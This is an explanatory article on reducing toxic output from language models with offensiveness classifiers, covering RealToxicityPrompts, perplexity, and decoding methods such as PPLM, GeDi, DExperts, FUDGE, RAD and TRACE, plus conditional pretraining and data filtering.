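# Steering language models with offensiveness classifiers, and what it costs in fluency

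## What is an offensiveness classifier, and how is its effect on a language model measured?

An offensiveness classifier is a program that scores a piece of text, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely people are to find it offensive. Websites and newspapers first used these classifiers to sort reader comments. Around 2020, researchers also began using their scores to steer a language model's choice of words away from offensive text or, less often, toward it. The model before this adjustment is called the base model.

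Anyone who steers a model this way has to measure both how much offensive text it produces and whether its text still reads well, because a model could avoid being offensive by producing only gibberish.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2, the small OpenAI model of 2019 on which much of this research rests, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

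p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)]

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the model can choose from only four next tokens: "good" with a logit of 3, "cold" with 2, "late" with 1 and "garbage" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Each token is about 2.7 times as likely as the next, because adding 1 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by e. A small change to a logit can therefore change the text a good deal.

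The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Two settings control how often unlikely tokens are drawn. Temperature divides all the logits before the softmax; values below 1 shift probability toward the likely tokens, and a value of 1 changes nothing. Nucleus sampling excludes the least likely tokens. With a cut-off of 0.9, the program draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the soup example, "good" and "cold" add up to 0.88, so "late" is also kept and "garbage" is excluded.

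### How a classifier learns to score offense

Offensiveness classifiers are trained on comments that people have rated. The best-known public collection comes from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017 and released its archive. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had crowd workers rate 1.8 million of these comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". About ten people rated each comment, though some comments had more than a hundred raters. The label is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, so a comment that seven out of ten found toxic has a label of 0.7.

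During training the classifier scores a comment, a loss function compares the score with the label, and the training program adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the loss smaller. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln(s) + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

where y is the label and s the score. For a label of 0.7 this quantity is lowest when the score is exactly 0.7. A score of 0.9 would cost more, and so would 0.5. Over many comments the classifier therefore learns to estimate what share of readers would object.

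A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that a reader objects to the text. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion of a rival classifier, gives the example of "You are an idiot", where a score of 0.8 indicates that eight out of ten people would call the comment toxic. Rieder and Skop (2021) also point out in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that the scores do not reflect severity. A mild insult that everybody recognizes can therefore score higher than a vicious remark that half the readers miss.

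The share also depends on who the readers are, and a single score averages over their differences. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold, and researchers usually choose 0.5. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), a study of bias in these classifiers, applies this threshold to the human labels themselves, which is common practice. In its examples from Civil Comments, "Who would read a book by a woman." has a label of 0.83 and counts as toxic, while a comment asking why someone had assumed that the nurses in a story were women has a label of 0.0 and does not. A classifier trained on the resulting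 yes-or-no labels estimates the chance that most raters would object, which differs slightly from the share of readers who would.

The choice of threshold matters more than headline accuracy figures suggest. The standard figure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, trained sixteen classifiers, and the best reached an AUC of 0.98. At a threshold of 0.5 that classifier caught 88% of what it should have flagged, but only 40% of its flags were right. Both numbers can hold at once because toxic comments are rare: about 8% of the collection. Even a modest rate of false alarms among the other 92% swamps the true hits. (The training set made this worse. Duchêne and colleagues had thrown out most of the harmless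 comments to balance it, which tends to push scores up.)

### The classifiers that researchers use

Researchers usually measure offensiveness with Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It takes a piece of text and returns scores, the main one being for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Separate scores cover insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks, sexually explicit text and severe toxicity.

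Most of the early steering studies relied on a version of Perspective that was a fairly simple convolutional neural network. *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that it was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and had an AUC of 0.97. Jigsaw also calibrated it, rescaling the raw outputs so that they could serve as probabilities. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a multilingual successor that reads text byte by byte and was trained on 38 million human-labeled records from the service's own traffic. Perspective makes systematic errors, for instance on harmless sentences that mention minority groups. The service is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

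Detoxify is the main alternative that anyone can download and run. Unitary, a content-moderation company, built it after Jigsaw held three public competitions for toxicity classifiers and none of the resulting models was publicly released. Detoxify consists of three models, one for each competition, as its makers explain in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. Its scores are probabilities too, and the advice in the GitHub discussion is to start with a threshold of 0.7 and adjust it to one's tolerance for false alarms and misses.

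Many researchers use neither and train their own classifier on the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data from the Jigsaw competitions. Steering methods often require this, because some use the classifier's internal gradients, and a web service such as Perspective returns only a score.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

Researchers measure how offensive a model's output is by giving it prompts to continue. The standard set is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took sentences from OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and scored them with Perspective. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5 and so on) and used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. Scored on their own, 21,744 of the prompts were toxic (0.5 or above) and 77,272 were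 not.

At least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must be openings of sentences that Perspective rated toxic as a whole, since half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more but only about a fifth of the prompts did. Some stop just before the toxic part. Among the non-toxic prompts that led every model to produce toxic text, Gehman and colleagues noticed opening quotation marks and unfinished phrases such as "full of". A model that continues one of these prompts offensively may be doing roughly what the human writer did.

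The test itself is simple. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them all. Gehman and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and, for nearly all models, nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.9. They summarized the scores in two ways:

- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest score among a prompt's continuations, then average these maxima over all prompts.
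- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Here is a small example with invented scores, for three prompts and four continuations each.

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.05, 0.12, 0.31, 0.07 | 0.31 | No |
| C | 0.45, 0.91, 0.55, 0.22 | 0.91 | Yes |

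The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.31 + 0.91) / 3, or about 0.61. The toxicity probability is 2/3, or about 0.67. Yet only a quarter of the continuations, three of twelve, reached 0.5.

Both measures therefore describe the worst of several continuations rather than typical output, and both rise with the number of continuations. If each continuation has a chance q of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − (1 − q)^25. For q = 0.025, that is 47%, compared with 22% for ten continuations. Figures are therefore comparable only when the number of continuations is the same, and the original study did not always keep it the same. For one very slow steering method, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt, which by itself makes that method look better. Figures from different years are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective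 and the same text could get a new score. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) documents this problem.

### Perplexity, fluency and coherence

The usual automatic check on readability is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N] )

where p_1 is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p_2 the probability it gave to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. The same number comes out if one multiplies the probabilities together, takes the reciprocal and then the Nth root.

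If a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the product of the probabilities is 0.0025. The reciprocal is 400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that, about 4.5. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four or five equally likely tokens at each step. If the third token were instead an odd one with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be about 14. A single odd word raises the perplexity of a long text much less.

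Studies of steering use perplexity in two ways. Some measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary human text. Gehman and colleagues did this with held-out web pages, on which unsteered GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.04. Others have the steered model write something and then compute the perplexity of that text under a separate model, often a larger one. Lower is better in both cases, but only the second method evaluates the text that readers would see. Researchers usually treat low perplexity of the output as a sign of fluency, though perplexity tracks fluency only loosely.

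Fluency means that text is grammatical and reads naturally. Coherence means that it makes sense and follows from what came before; some studies call this, or parts of it, plausibility, topicality or relevance. Text can easily have one quality without the other. After "The nurse checked the chart and", the continuation "the mountains export copper every spring" is fluent but incoherent, while "then she give to patient medicine" is coherent but not fluent. Perplexity doesn't distinguish between these failures, since an ungrammatical word and an irrelevant one can be equally improbable. Researchers who want to measure the two qualities separately ask human readers to rate each one.

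### The problem in 2020

The first results on RealToxicityPrompts made steering look necessary. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues tested five base models, and on the non-toxic prompts alone the toxicity probability was 0.60 for GPT-1, 0.48 for GPT-2 and 0.50 for GPT-3, a vastly larger model than the other two. CTRL, a model that writes in the style of a chosen source, scored 0.50 for general web text and 0.44 when set to imitate Wikipedia. GPT-2's figure is about what one would get if one continuation in forty were toxic for every prompt, so most of its output was harmless, but an autocomplete system with many users would have produced something ugly every day. The toxicity probably came from the training data, since Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set as toxic. Retraining on cleaner text was expensive, but classifiers already existed. Google's *When computers learn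 to swear* explains that Google had offered Perspective to publishers so that they could flag comments for moderators or show commenters, as they typed, how toxic their words might be. Perspective had a narrow purpose, but it and similar classifiers could score any English text, including a language model's unfinished sentences.

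## How can a classifier steer a model word by word?

A classifier can steer a language model by changing its next-token probabilities, without changing the base model's parameters. At each step, the program lowers the probabilities of candidate tokens that would make the text more offensive, raises the others, and then draws a token. This method is usually called classifier-guided decoding, as in the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026). Researchers also call it weighted decoding, or detoxification when the aim is less toxic text.

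### Bayes' rule and the guidance strength

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. For each candidate token,

P(token | text, not offensive) ∝ P(token | text) × P(not offensive | text + token)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program multiplies the two factors for every candidate, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1. The base model supplies the first factor, and the second is one minus the classifier's offensiveness score for the text with the candidate added.

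Most methods also raise the classifier's factor to a power w, the guidance strength:

new probability ∝ P(token | text) × P(not offensive | text + token)^w

A strength of 0 leaves the base model unchanged, 1 is Bayes' rule, and higher values give the classifier more say. Suppose the text so far is "The waiter was" and there are only three candidates (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Base probability | Non-offensive score | Result at strength 1 | Result at strength 3 |
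|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| slow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| kind | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

At strength 1 the products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.18, which add up to 0.47, and dividing each by 0.47 gives the fourth column. At strength 3 the scores become 0.001, 0.512 and 0.729 before the multiplication, and the model draws "stupid" about once in 600 times, compared with once in two without steering.

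The exponent can be read as a number of readers who must all accept the text. If 0.8 is the chance that one randomly picked reader accepts it, then 0.8³ is the chance that three readers picked independently all do. At very high strengths, even a small difference between two acceptable scores can outweigh the base model's preference. At strength 30, for example, "kind" gets 96% and "slow" only 4%, although "slow" is a mild word that the base model preferred.

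Bayes' rule justifies only a strength of 1. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) notes that raising the strength would be trivial but would depart from the rule, and leaves it at 1. Most other researchers choose the strength by trial and error.

The same formula looks simpler in logits, since multiplying a probability amounts to adding to its logit:

new logit = z + w × ln P(not offensive | text + token)

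At strength 1, the logit falls by 2.3 for "stupid", 0.22 for "slow" and 0.11 for "kind". Nearly all the methods below amount to adding a number to each logit, but they differ in what that number is and how they get it.

The simplest way to steer a model with a classifier would be to run the classifier once for every token in the vocabulary, which for GPT-2 means about 50,000 runs to write a single token. A web service such as Perspective is impractical for this, because even with only 50 candidates per step, a 20-token continuation would take 1,000 requests. The classifier must also score unfinished sentences, although most classifiers were trained on whole comments.

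### PPLM: changing the model's hidden states

One way to avoid scoring 50,000 candidates is to intervene before the model computes any logits. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) did this with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, using a method called PPLM.

As a transformer (the kind of network behind GPT-2 and its successors) processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers for each token, the hidden states. It stores some of them so that it need not process the whole text again at the next step. Call this stored record H. The earlier text affects what the model writes next only through H, so a small change to H changes the continuation without changing a word already on the page. PPLM goes through these steps for every token:

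1. A small classifier attached to the hidden states computes p(a | H), the probability that the text has the wanted attribute a. Here a is "not offensive".
2. The program computes the gradient g of ln p(a | H). This is the direction in which a small change to H raises the classifier's probability fastest.
3. The program moves H a short way in that direction. The accumulated change ΔH starts at zero, and each update is ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ, where α is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and γ controls how far the program evens out that length.
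4. After 3 to 10 such updates, the model recomputes its logits from H + ΔH, and the program draws a token.

The classifier can be tiny because the base model's hidden states already contain most of the information it needs about the text. Dathathri and colleagues used a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute, applied to the average of the hidden states. For toxicity, they trained it on labeled comments from one of the Jigsaw competitions.

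The danger is that nothing in steps 1 to 3 requires the result to be English. Dathathri and colleagues warn that the procedure, left unchecked, soon produces the text equivalent of an adversarial example: an input that gets a high score from the classifier and makes no sense. They added two brakes. One is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new token probabilities have moved from the base model's. The other mixes the two sets of probabilities:

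final probability ∝ (changed probability)^m × (base probability)^(1 − m)

with m between 0.8 and 0.95. This second brake is gentler than it looks. Take a token to which the base model gave one chance in 10,000 and the changed model gives 0.5. With m = 0.9 its weight is still about 0.21 before rescaling.

PPLM also evaluates each change to H only one token ahead. The program feeds the model a blend of all the possible next tokens, weighted by probability, and the classifier scores the result.

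The method needs full access to the base model, because computing the gradients requires the model's parameters and hidden states. It is also so slow that Gehman and colleagues generated fewer continuations with it than with other methods.

### GeDi: two predictions that score every token

A language model produces a number for each of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary in a single run, and in *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) turned such numbers into classifier scores. They further trained a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on Jigsaw comments, putting one control token before each toxic comment and another before each non-toxic one. Depending on the control token, the resulting model predicts the next token of a toxic comment or of a non-toxic one.

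Bayes' rule, used in the other direction, turns the two predictions into a classification. If toxic and clean comments are equally common to begin with,

P(clean | text) = P(text | clean) / [P(text | clean) + P(text | toxic)]

where P(text | clean) is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token under the "clean" marker. At each step the program runs this guide model twice, once with each marker, and gets a score for every possible next token. An ordinary classifier that reads from left to right would need one run per candidate.

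Suppose the text so far is neutral, and "idiot" has a probability of 0.0005 after the clean marker and 0.02 after the toxic one. Its score is 0.0005 / 0.0205, or about 0.02. If "article" has a probability of 0.01 after both markers, its score stays at the neutral 0.5. Words that are typical of comment sections in general therefore don't change the score. Krause and colleagues illustrate this with a guide trained on movie reviews, which gives high probability to words like "cinematic" in both good and bad reviews. Such a model turned prompts on other subjects into movie reviews when it generated text by itself, but mostly didn't when it guided GPT-2.

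GeDi then multiplies the base model's probabilities by these scores, raised to the guidance strength. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ran it at the recommended strength of 30. This is less extreme than the waiter example would suggest, because Krause and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by the length of the text, which makes GeDi's scores flatter than ordinary ones. If "idiot" comes up as the twentieth token of an otherwise neutral text, its score is about 0.45 instead of 0.02 (leaving aside a learned scaling factor). Raising that score to the power of 30 cuts the word's weight to about 6% of a neutral word's, while the undivided score at strength 1 would cut it to about 5%. A strength of 30 in GeDi can therefore have roughly the same effect as plain Bayes, so strengths from different methods are not comparable.

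After reweighting, the program filters the tokens. It ranks them by clean score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until together they hold a minimum share of the new probability, only 20% at the recommended setting. It also keeps any token with a clean score above 0.8 and removes the rest. This filter is much blunter than Bayes' rule because it reduces the probability of every removed token to zero.

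GeDi needs the base model's logits but not its gradients. The guide must also split text into the same tokens as the base model, because the program matches the two models' probabilities token by token.

### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

Liu and colleagues also use two predictions, but from two separate models, and they skip the classification step. The expert is a GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic comments, and the anti-expert is a GPT-2 trained further on toxic ones. At each step the program adds the difference between their logits to the base model's:

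new logit = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z⁺ comes from the expert, z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α is the guidance strength, which Liu and colleagues set to 2. In terms of probabilities,

new probability ∝ P(token) × [P⁺(token) / P⁻(token)]^α

In the paper's illustration, the text so far is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic model gives more weight to "her" as the next word than to "his". Neither word is offensive, so a list of bad words would allow both, but the two models predict different continuations of the sentence.

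The ratio can make rare tokens far too likely. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.0001, the token usually makes no sense in that position. But if it is 100 times likelier under the expert than under the anti-expert, then at α = 2 the program multiplies its probability by 10,000. Its weight becomes 1, which is more than any sensible word started with. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues first apply nucleus sampling to the base model alone and set the logit of every excluded token to minus infinity. Only then do they add the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits, which cannot restore an excluded token. However, this means the experts can only change the probabilities of the remaining tokens, so if all of those are offensive, the program will still produce an offensive one.

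DExperts and GeDi behave differently on harmless text, though they look similar. GeDi multiplies each candidate word's probability by another probability, which cannot exceed 1. Once a text is clearly polite, that multiplier is close to 1 for nearly every candidate, so the base model's probabilities barely change. DExperts multiplies by a ratio, which has no upper limit. If polite commenters write "committee" twice as often as rude ones, DExperts at α = 2 makes the word four times as likely relative to a neutral one, even in text that could not offend anyone.

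Liu and colleagues took their labeled data from Civil Comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had marked it toxic, and as non-toxic if none had, which gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones. Training on only about 650 toxic comments, for three minutes on one graphics processor, still reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. A variant uses only the anti-expert, with the base model in place of the expert, so it needs no non-toxic examples. Suitable text is easier to find in English than in other languages, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identifies a shortage of good experts for those other languages as the bottleneck.

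The method needs only logits from the base model, and it can work without the full set. Liu and colleagues used it to steer a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's web service, which at the time returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens.

### The trouble with unfinished sentences

The second factor in Bayes' rule is the probability that the finished text will not be offensive, but at most steps the classifier has only part of the text. "My neighbor is such" contains nothing offensive, so a classifier trained on whole comments will pass it. A few words later, every likely continuation may be an insult, and steering then comes too late or forces the model to choose an odd word.

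What the formula really calls for is an average over everything that could follow:

P(not offensive | text) = sum over all continuations of [P(continuation | text) × P(not offensive | text + continuation)]

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, call this the expected attribute probability. Suppose that after "My neighbor is such" the model would write something nasty 60% of the time, with a non-offensive score of 0.1, and something friendly 40% of the time, with a score of 0.95. The average is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.44. If "My neighbor is kind" averages 0.95, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of "kind" over "such" by more than two before any insult has appeared.

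Nobody can compute this sum for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10^94 ways to add twenty tokens. Every steering method therefore uses a shortcut. PPLM's is about the crudest, since it looks only one token ahead.

In FUDGE, Yang and Klein train a classifier to predict a finished text's label from its opening tokens. They cut each training text after its first token, after its second and so on, and give every fragment the label of the finished text, so a ten-token comment becomes ten training examples. If 70 of 100 training comments that begin with "You are such a" are toxic, the classifier does best by scoring that fragment at 0.7.

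At each step, FUDGE takes the base model's 200 most likely next tokens and runs the classifier on the text extended by each one. It multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's probability that the text will have the desired attribute, then rescales the results to sum to one. FUDGE needs only the base model's logits, labeled text, and a classifier that uses the same tokens as the base model. To impose several conditions at once, it adds the log-probabilities from several classifiers.

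Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topics and formality instead of toxicity, and one of the poems shows how it forecasts. FUDGE had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", which rhymes but would have been only the eighth syllable. It wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth.

A classifier trained on fragments learns how the texts in its training data tend to continue, but the formula requires a prediction of how the base model would continue. For the couplets, Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch by training on 10 million texts that GPT-2 had written. A classifier trained on Civil Comments learns how people continue comments, which may be a poor guide to how GPT-2 continues a news story. Where commenters are ruder than reporters, the classifier will probably overestimate the chance that the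 story turns offensive.

### RAD: a reward model that reads from left to right

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, apply the same idea to toxicity with less computation. Their method, RAD, uses a classifier, which they call a reward model, to give a text a score ρ from 0 to 1, higher for less toxic text. They built it from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and trained it on 2 million rated comments from Civil Comments. Each comment's label was based on the fraction of raters who found it toxic, rather than a yes or no.

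Like FUDGE's classifier, the reward model learns from every fragment. For a comment of l tokens the loss is a weighted average of squared errors:

loss = [1 × (r_1 − y)² + 2 × (r_2 − y)² + … + l × (r_l − y)²] / [l(l + 1)/2]

where r_t is the prediction after t tokens and y the correct value for the whole comment. Later predictions count for more. In a ten-token comment the last one has 18% of the weight and the first one less than 2%, which makes sense, because hardly anyone could forecast a comment from its first word.

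During generation RAD takes the k likeliest tokens (Deng and Raffel used 20 or 50), gets a reward for each and computes

new logit = z + β × ρ

where β is the guidance strength. RAD adds the reward itself, whereas Bayes' rule adds its logarithm, and this changes what the strength means. Under Bayes' rule a score close to zero costs a token nearly everything. Under RAD a token can never gain or lose more than β relative to another. In return, differences between good scores count as much as differences between bad ones. With the waiter example and β = 10, "kind" gets 64%, "slow" 36% and "stupid" 0.05%. Deng and Raffel went up to 300 with GPT-2, where a difference of 0.01 in reward is enough to multiply a token's odds by 20.

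RAD saves computation by using a classifier that processes text strictly from left to right, so its results for earlier tokens never change. RAD stores those results and processes only the newest token for each candidate. A classifier that lets every word influence how it represents every other word would have to process the whole text again for each new token. If the text is m tokens long and there are k candidates per step, RAD's work grows with k × m instead of k × m². But the stored results take up memory for every candidate.

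### Estimating where a sentence is heading

A forecast learned from labeled fragments has to capture both what is likely to come next and how offensive that would be. TRACE, a method by Weng and colleagues, separates the two. It replaces the base model, for forecasting only, with one simple enough for a computer to add up all the continuations exactly.

The simple model is a hidden Markov model. At every step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. Weng and colleagues had the base model write up to 10 million texts and fitted the hidden Markov model to them. They paired it with an equally simple classifier, which gives each token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and scores a text by multiplying the weights of its tokens.

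Because both parts are so simple, the average over all futures follows from a short recursion. Let F(s, n) be the expected product of the weights of the next n tokens, starting from state s. Then F(s, 0) = 1 and

F(s, n) = sum over next states s′ of [P(s′ | s) × (average token weight in s′) × F(s′, n − 1)]

Take a toy model with two states, "calm" and "hostile". Tokens from the calm state have an average weight of 0.99 and tokens from the hostile state 0.80. A calm text stays calm with a probability of 0.9, and a hostile one stays hostile with a probability of 0.7. With one token to go, F is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.97 from the calm state and 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.86 from the hostile one. With two tokens to go, the same calculation gives 0.93 and 0.77. The program never lists a single continuation, and it can fill in the whole table of F before it starts writing. (Real hidden states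 have no such tidy meanings, and there are thousands of them.)

While writing, the program tracks the probability of each state given the text so far. For every candidate token, it updates those probabilities, looks up F, and multiplies by the weights of the tokens already written. The result replaces the classifier's factor in Bayes' rule.

The method's weak point is its classifier, which gives each token one fixed weight and so rates "not stupid" as no less toxic than "stupid". Weng and colleagues confirm that their word weights match Perspective's scores less closely than a neural network does. They still report less toxic output than with GeDi or FUDGE, which would mean that an exact forecast can make up for a crude classifier. However, they took most of the figures for competing methods from earlier papers, so the comparison is loose.

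The hidden Markov model has its own weakness, which is that it can lose information about earlier words. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with the words "they fired the coach after just one". A reader expects "season" or "game" to come next. Replacing "coach" with "employee" changes what the reader expects, but the hidden Markov model's predictions stay almost the same.

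Their remedy, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), uses the base model to encode the text so far. GPT-2 already condenses that text into a hidden state of 1,280 numbers to choose its next token. LTLA adds one layer that converts those numbers into probabilities for the hidden Markov model's states, and the recursion starts from these probabilities. The program does this conversion once per step and then updates the state probabilities for all candidate tokens in a single operation, so it need not run GPT-2 again for each candidate. The table of F stays valid throughout because the text changes only the starting probabilities.

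This improved the forecasts, lowering the simple model's perplexity on the base model's continuations by about 10 to 15%, and by 60% for the next token. Some of the loss is unavoidable because, with the usual 4,096 states, at most 12 bits of information about the past can reach the forecast, however good the added layer is. Steered text was only slightly less toxic than with TRACE, perhaps because LTLA keeps the same kind of word-weight classifier.

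### Speed and access

Krause and colleagues timed a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 at 0.060 seconds per token without steering, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. Liu and colleagues found a wider gap with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, which took 0.094 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation without steering and 25.39 seconds with PPLM. At those rates, generating 25 continuations for each of their 10,000 prompts on one processor would have taken 73 days with PPLM and six and a half hours without steering. They tested PPLM on 1,000 prompts.

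Deng and Raffel list PPLM as needing only four times the base model's computation. Their figure counts arithmetic operations and assumes one update per token. Computing a gradient takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forward, so n updates take about as much as 1 + 3n forward runs. That is 4 runs for one update, but 31 for the ten updates that Krause and Liu and their colleagues used. The measured times are higher still, presumably because the count leaves out overhead.

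| Method | What it needs from the base model | What it needs to learn from | Time or computation, unsteered model = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Hidden states and gradients | Labeled comments, for a one-layer classifier | 52 (Krause and colleagues); 270 (Liu and colleagues) |
| GeDi | Logits | Toxic and non-toxic comments | 1.6 (Krause and colleagues); 2.9 (Liu and colleagues) |
| FUDGE | Logits of the top 200 tokens | Labeled texts, cut at every point | No comparable figure |
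| DExperts | Logits of the tokens left after the cut | Toxic comments and, preferably, non-toxic ones | 2.0 to 3.6, depending on the experts' size |
| RAD | Logits of the top 20 or 50 tokens | Comments with graded ratings | 3.4 (estimate) |
| LTLA | Logits and the last hidden state | Texts scored by Perspective, plus millions of texts written by the base model | 1.14 |

How much computation GeDi, DExperts and RAD add depends mostly on the size of the guide relative to the base model. GeDi's 345-million-parameter guide runs twice per token, which adds about half to the computation of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and nearly doubles that of a model half the size. For Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Deng and Raffel estimate that GeDi would add 1%, DExperts 2% and RAD 3%. A larger base model doesn't reduce PPLM's relative overhead in this way, because PPLM's updates run through the base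 model itself.

With larger models, the extra computation hardly matters, and compatibility becomes the main obstacle. RAD worked less well when Deng and Raffel moved it from GPT-2 to LLaMA. They suspect this is because LLaMA splits text into tokens differently from the GPT-2 reward model, which therefore received text split in unfamiliar places. They recommend using a small reward model from the same family as the base model. The older methods transfer less well than RAD. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes GeDi and DExperts as heavily engineered for GPT-2, and its comparison on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 includes only one of the six methods in the table, RAD.

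## Where else can the classifier's signal enter: training, finished drafts or hidden states?

Guided decoding uses the classifier as the model picks each token. A developer can also use it to change what the model learns in training or to choose among finished drafts. Another option is to change the model's hidden states, as PPLM does, but with a direction computed in advance instead of a new gradient for each token.

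### Control tokens

GeDi's guide model learned to write toxic or clean comments depending on the control token in front of them. A base model can learn the same thing during its own training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call this conditional training:

1. Split every training document into sentences and score each sentence with Detoxify.
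2. Put a "good" marker before each sentence that scores below a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others.
3. Train the model to predict the next token as usual, markers included.
4. At generation time, begin the text with the good marker.

The model still learns vocabulary and facts from the offensive sentences, but it learns to predict such sentences only after the bad marker. The classifier doesn't need to run when the model is used.

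Korbak and colleagues trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch this way, on 3.3 billion tokens. Its unprompted text had an average Detoxify score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinarily trained copy. It did at least as well on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, though its text was less varied. Detoxify both labeled the training sentences and graded the results, so some of this thirteenfold drop may reflect Detoxify's quirks. Korbak and colleagues also had another model write prompts meant to draw out offensive replies, and fed the most successful ones back as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained model remained far less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity score was still rising.

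The timing of the markers also mattered, because large models are slow to lose what they have learned. Two other copies trained normally on the first half or nine-tenths of the data and with markers only after that, and both ended up more toxic than the copy trained with markers from the start.

Google used control tokens in PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. Korbak and colleagues cite it as a follow-up that got good results on toxicity with only a fraction of the pretraining data marked.

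### Removing or rewriting the training text

The crudest way to use a classifier in training is to delete text that scores too high. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on versions of C4, a large collection of web text, filtered by Perspective score. Korbak and colleagues dropped documents with a high average score and repeated the remaining ones to make up the lost tokens. This was the second-best method for reducing toxicity, after conditional training, but it lowered LAMBADA accuracy. Filtering can also amplify social biases.

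Filtering toxic text out of the training data still leaves much of the toxicity in a model's output. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text, after replacing every example that Detoxify scored above 0.25. The toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.59 to 0.36. With toxic prompts it was still 0.51, perhaps because even a model trained on filtered text tends to continue a prompt in the same style.

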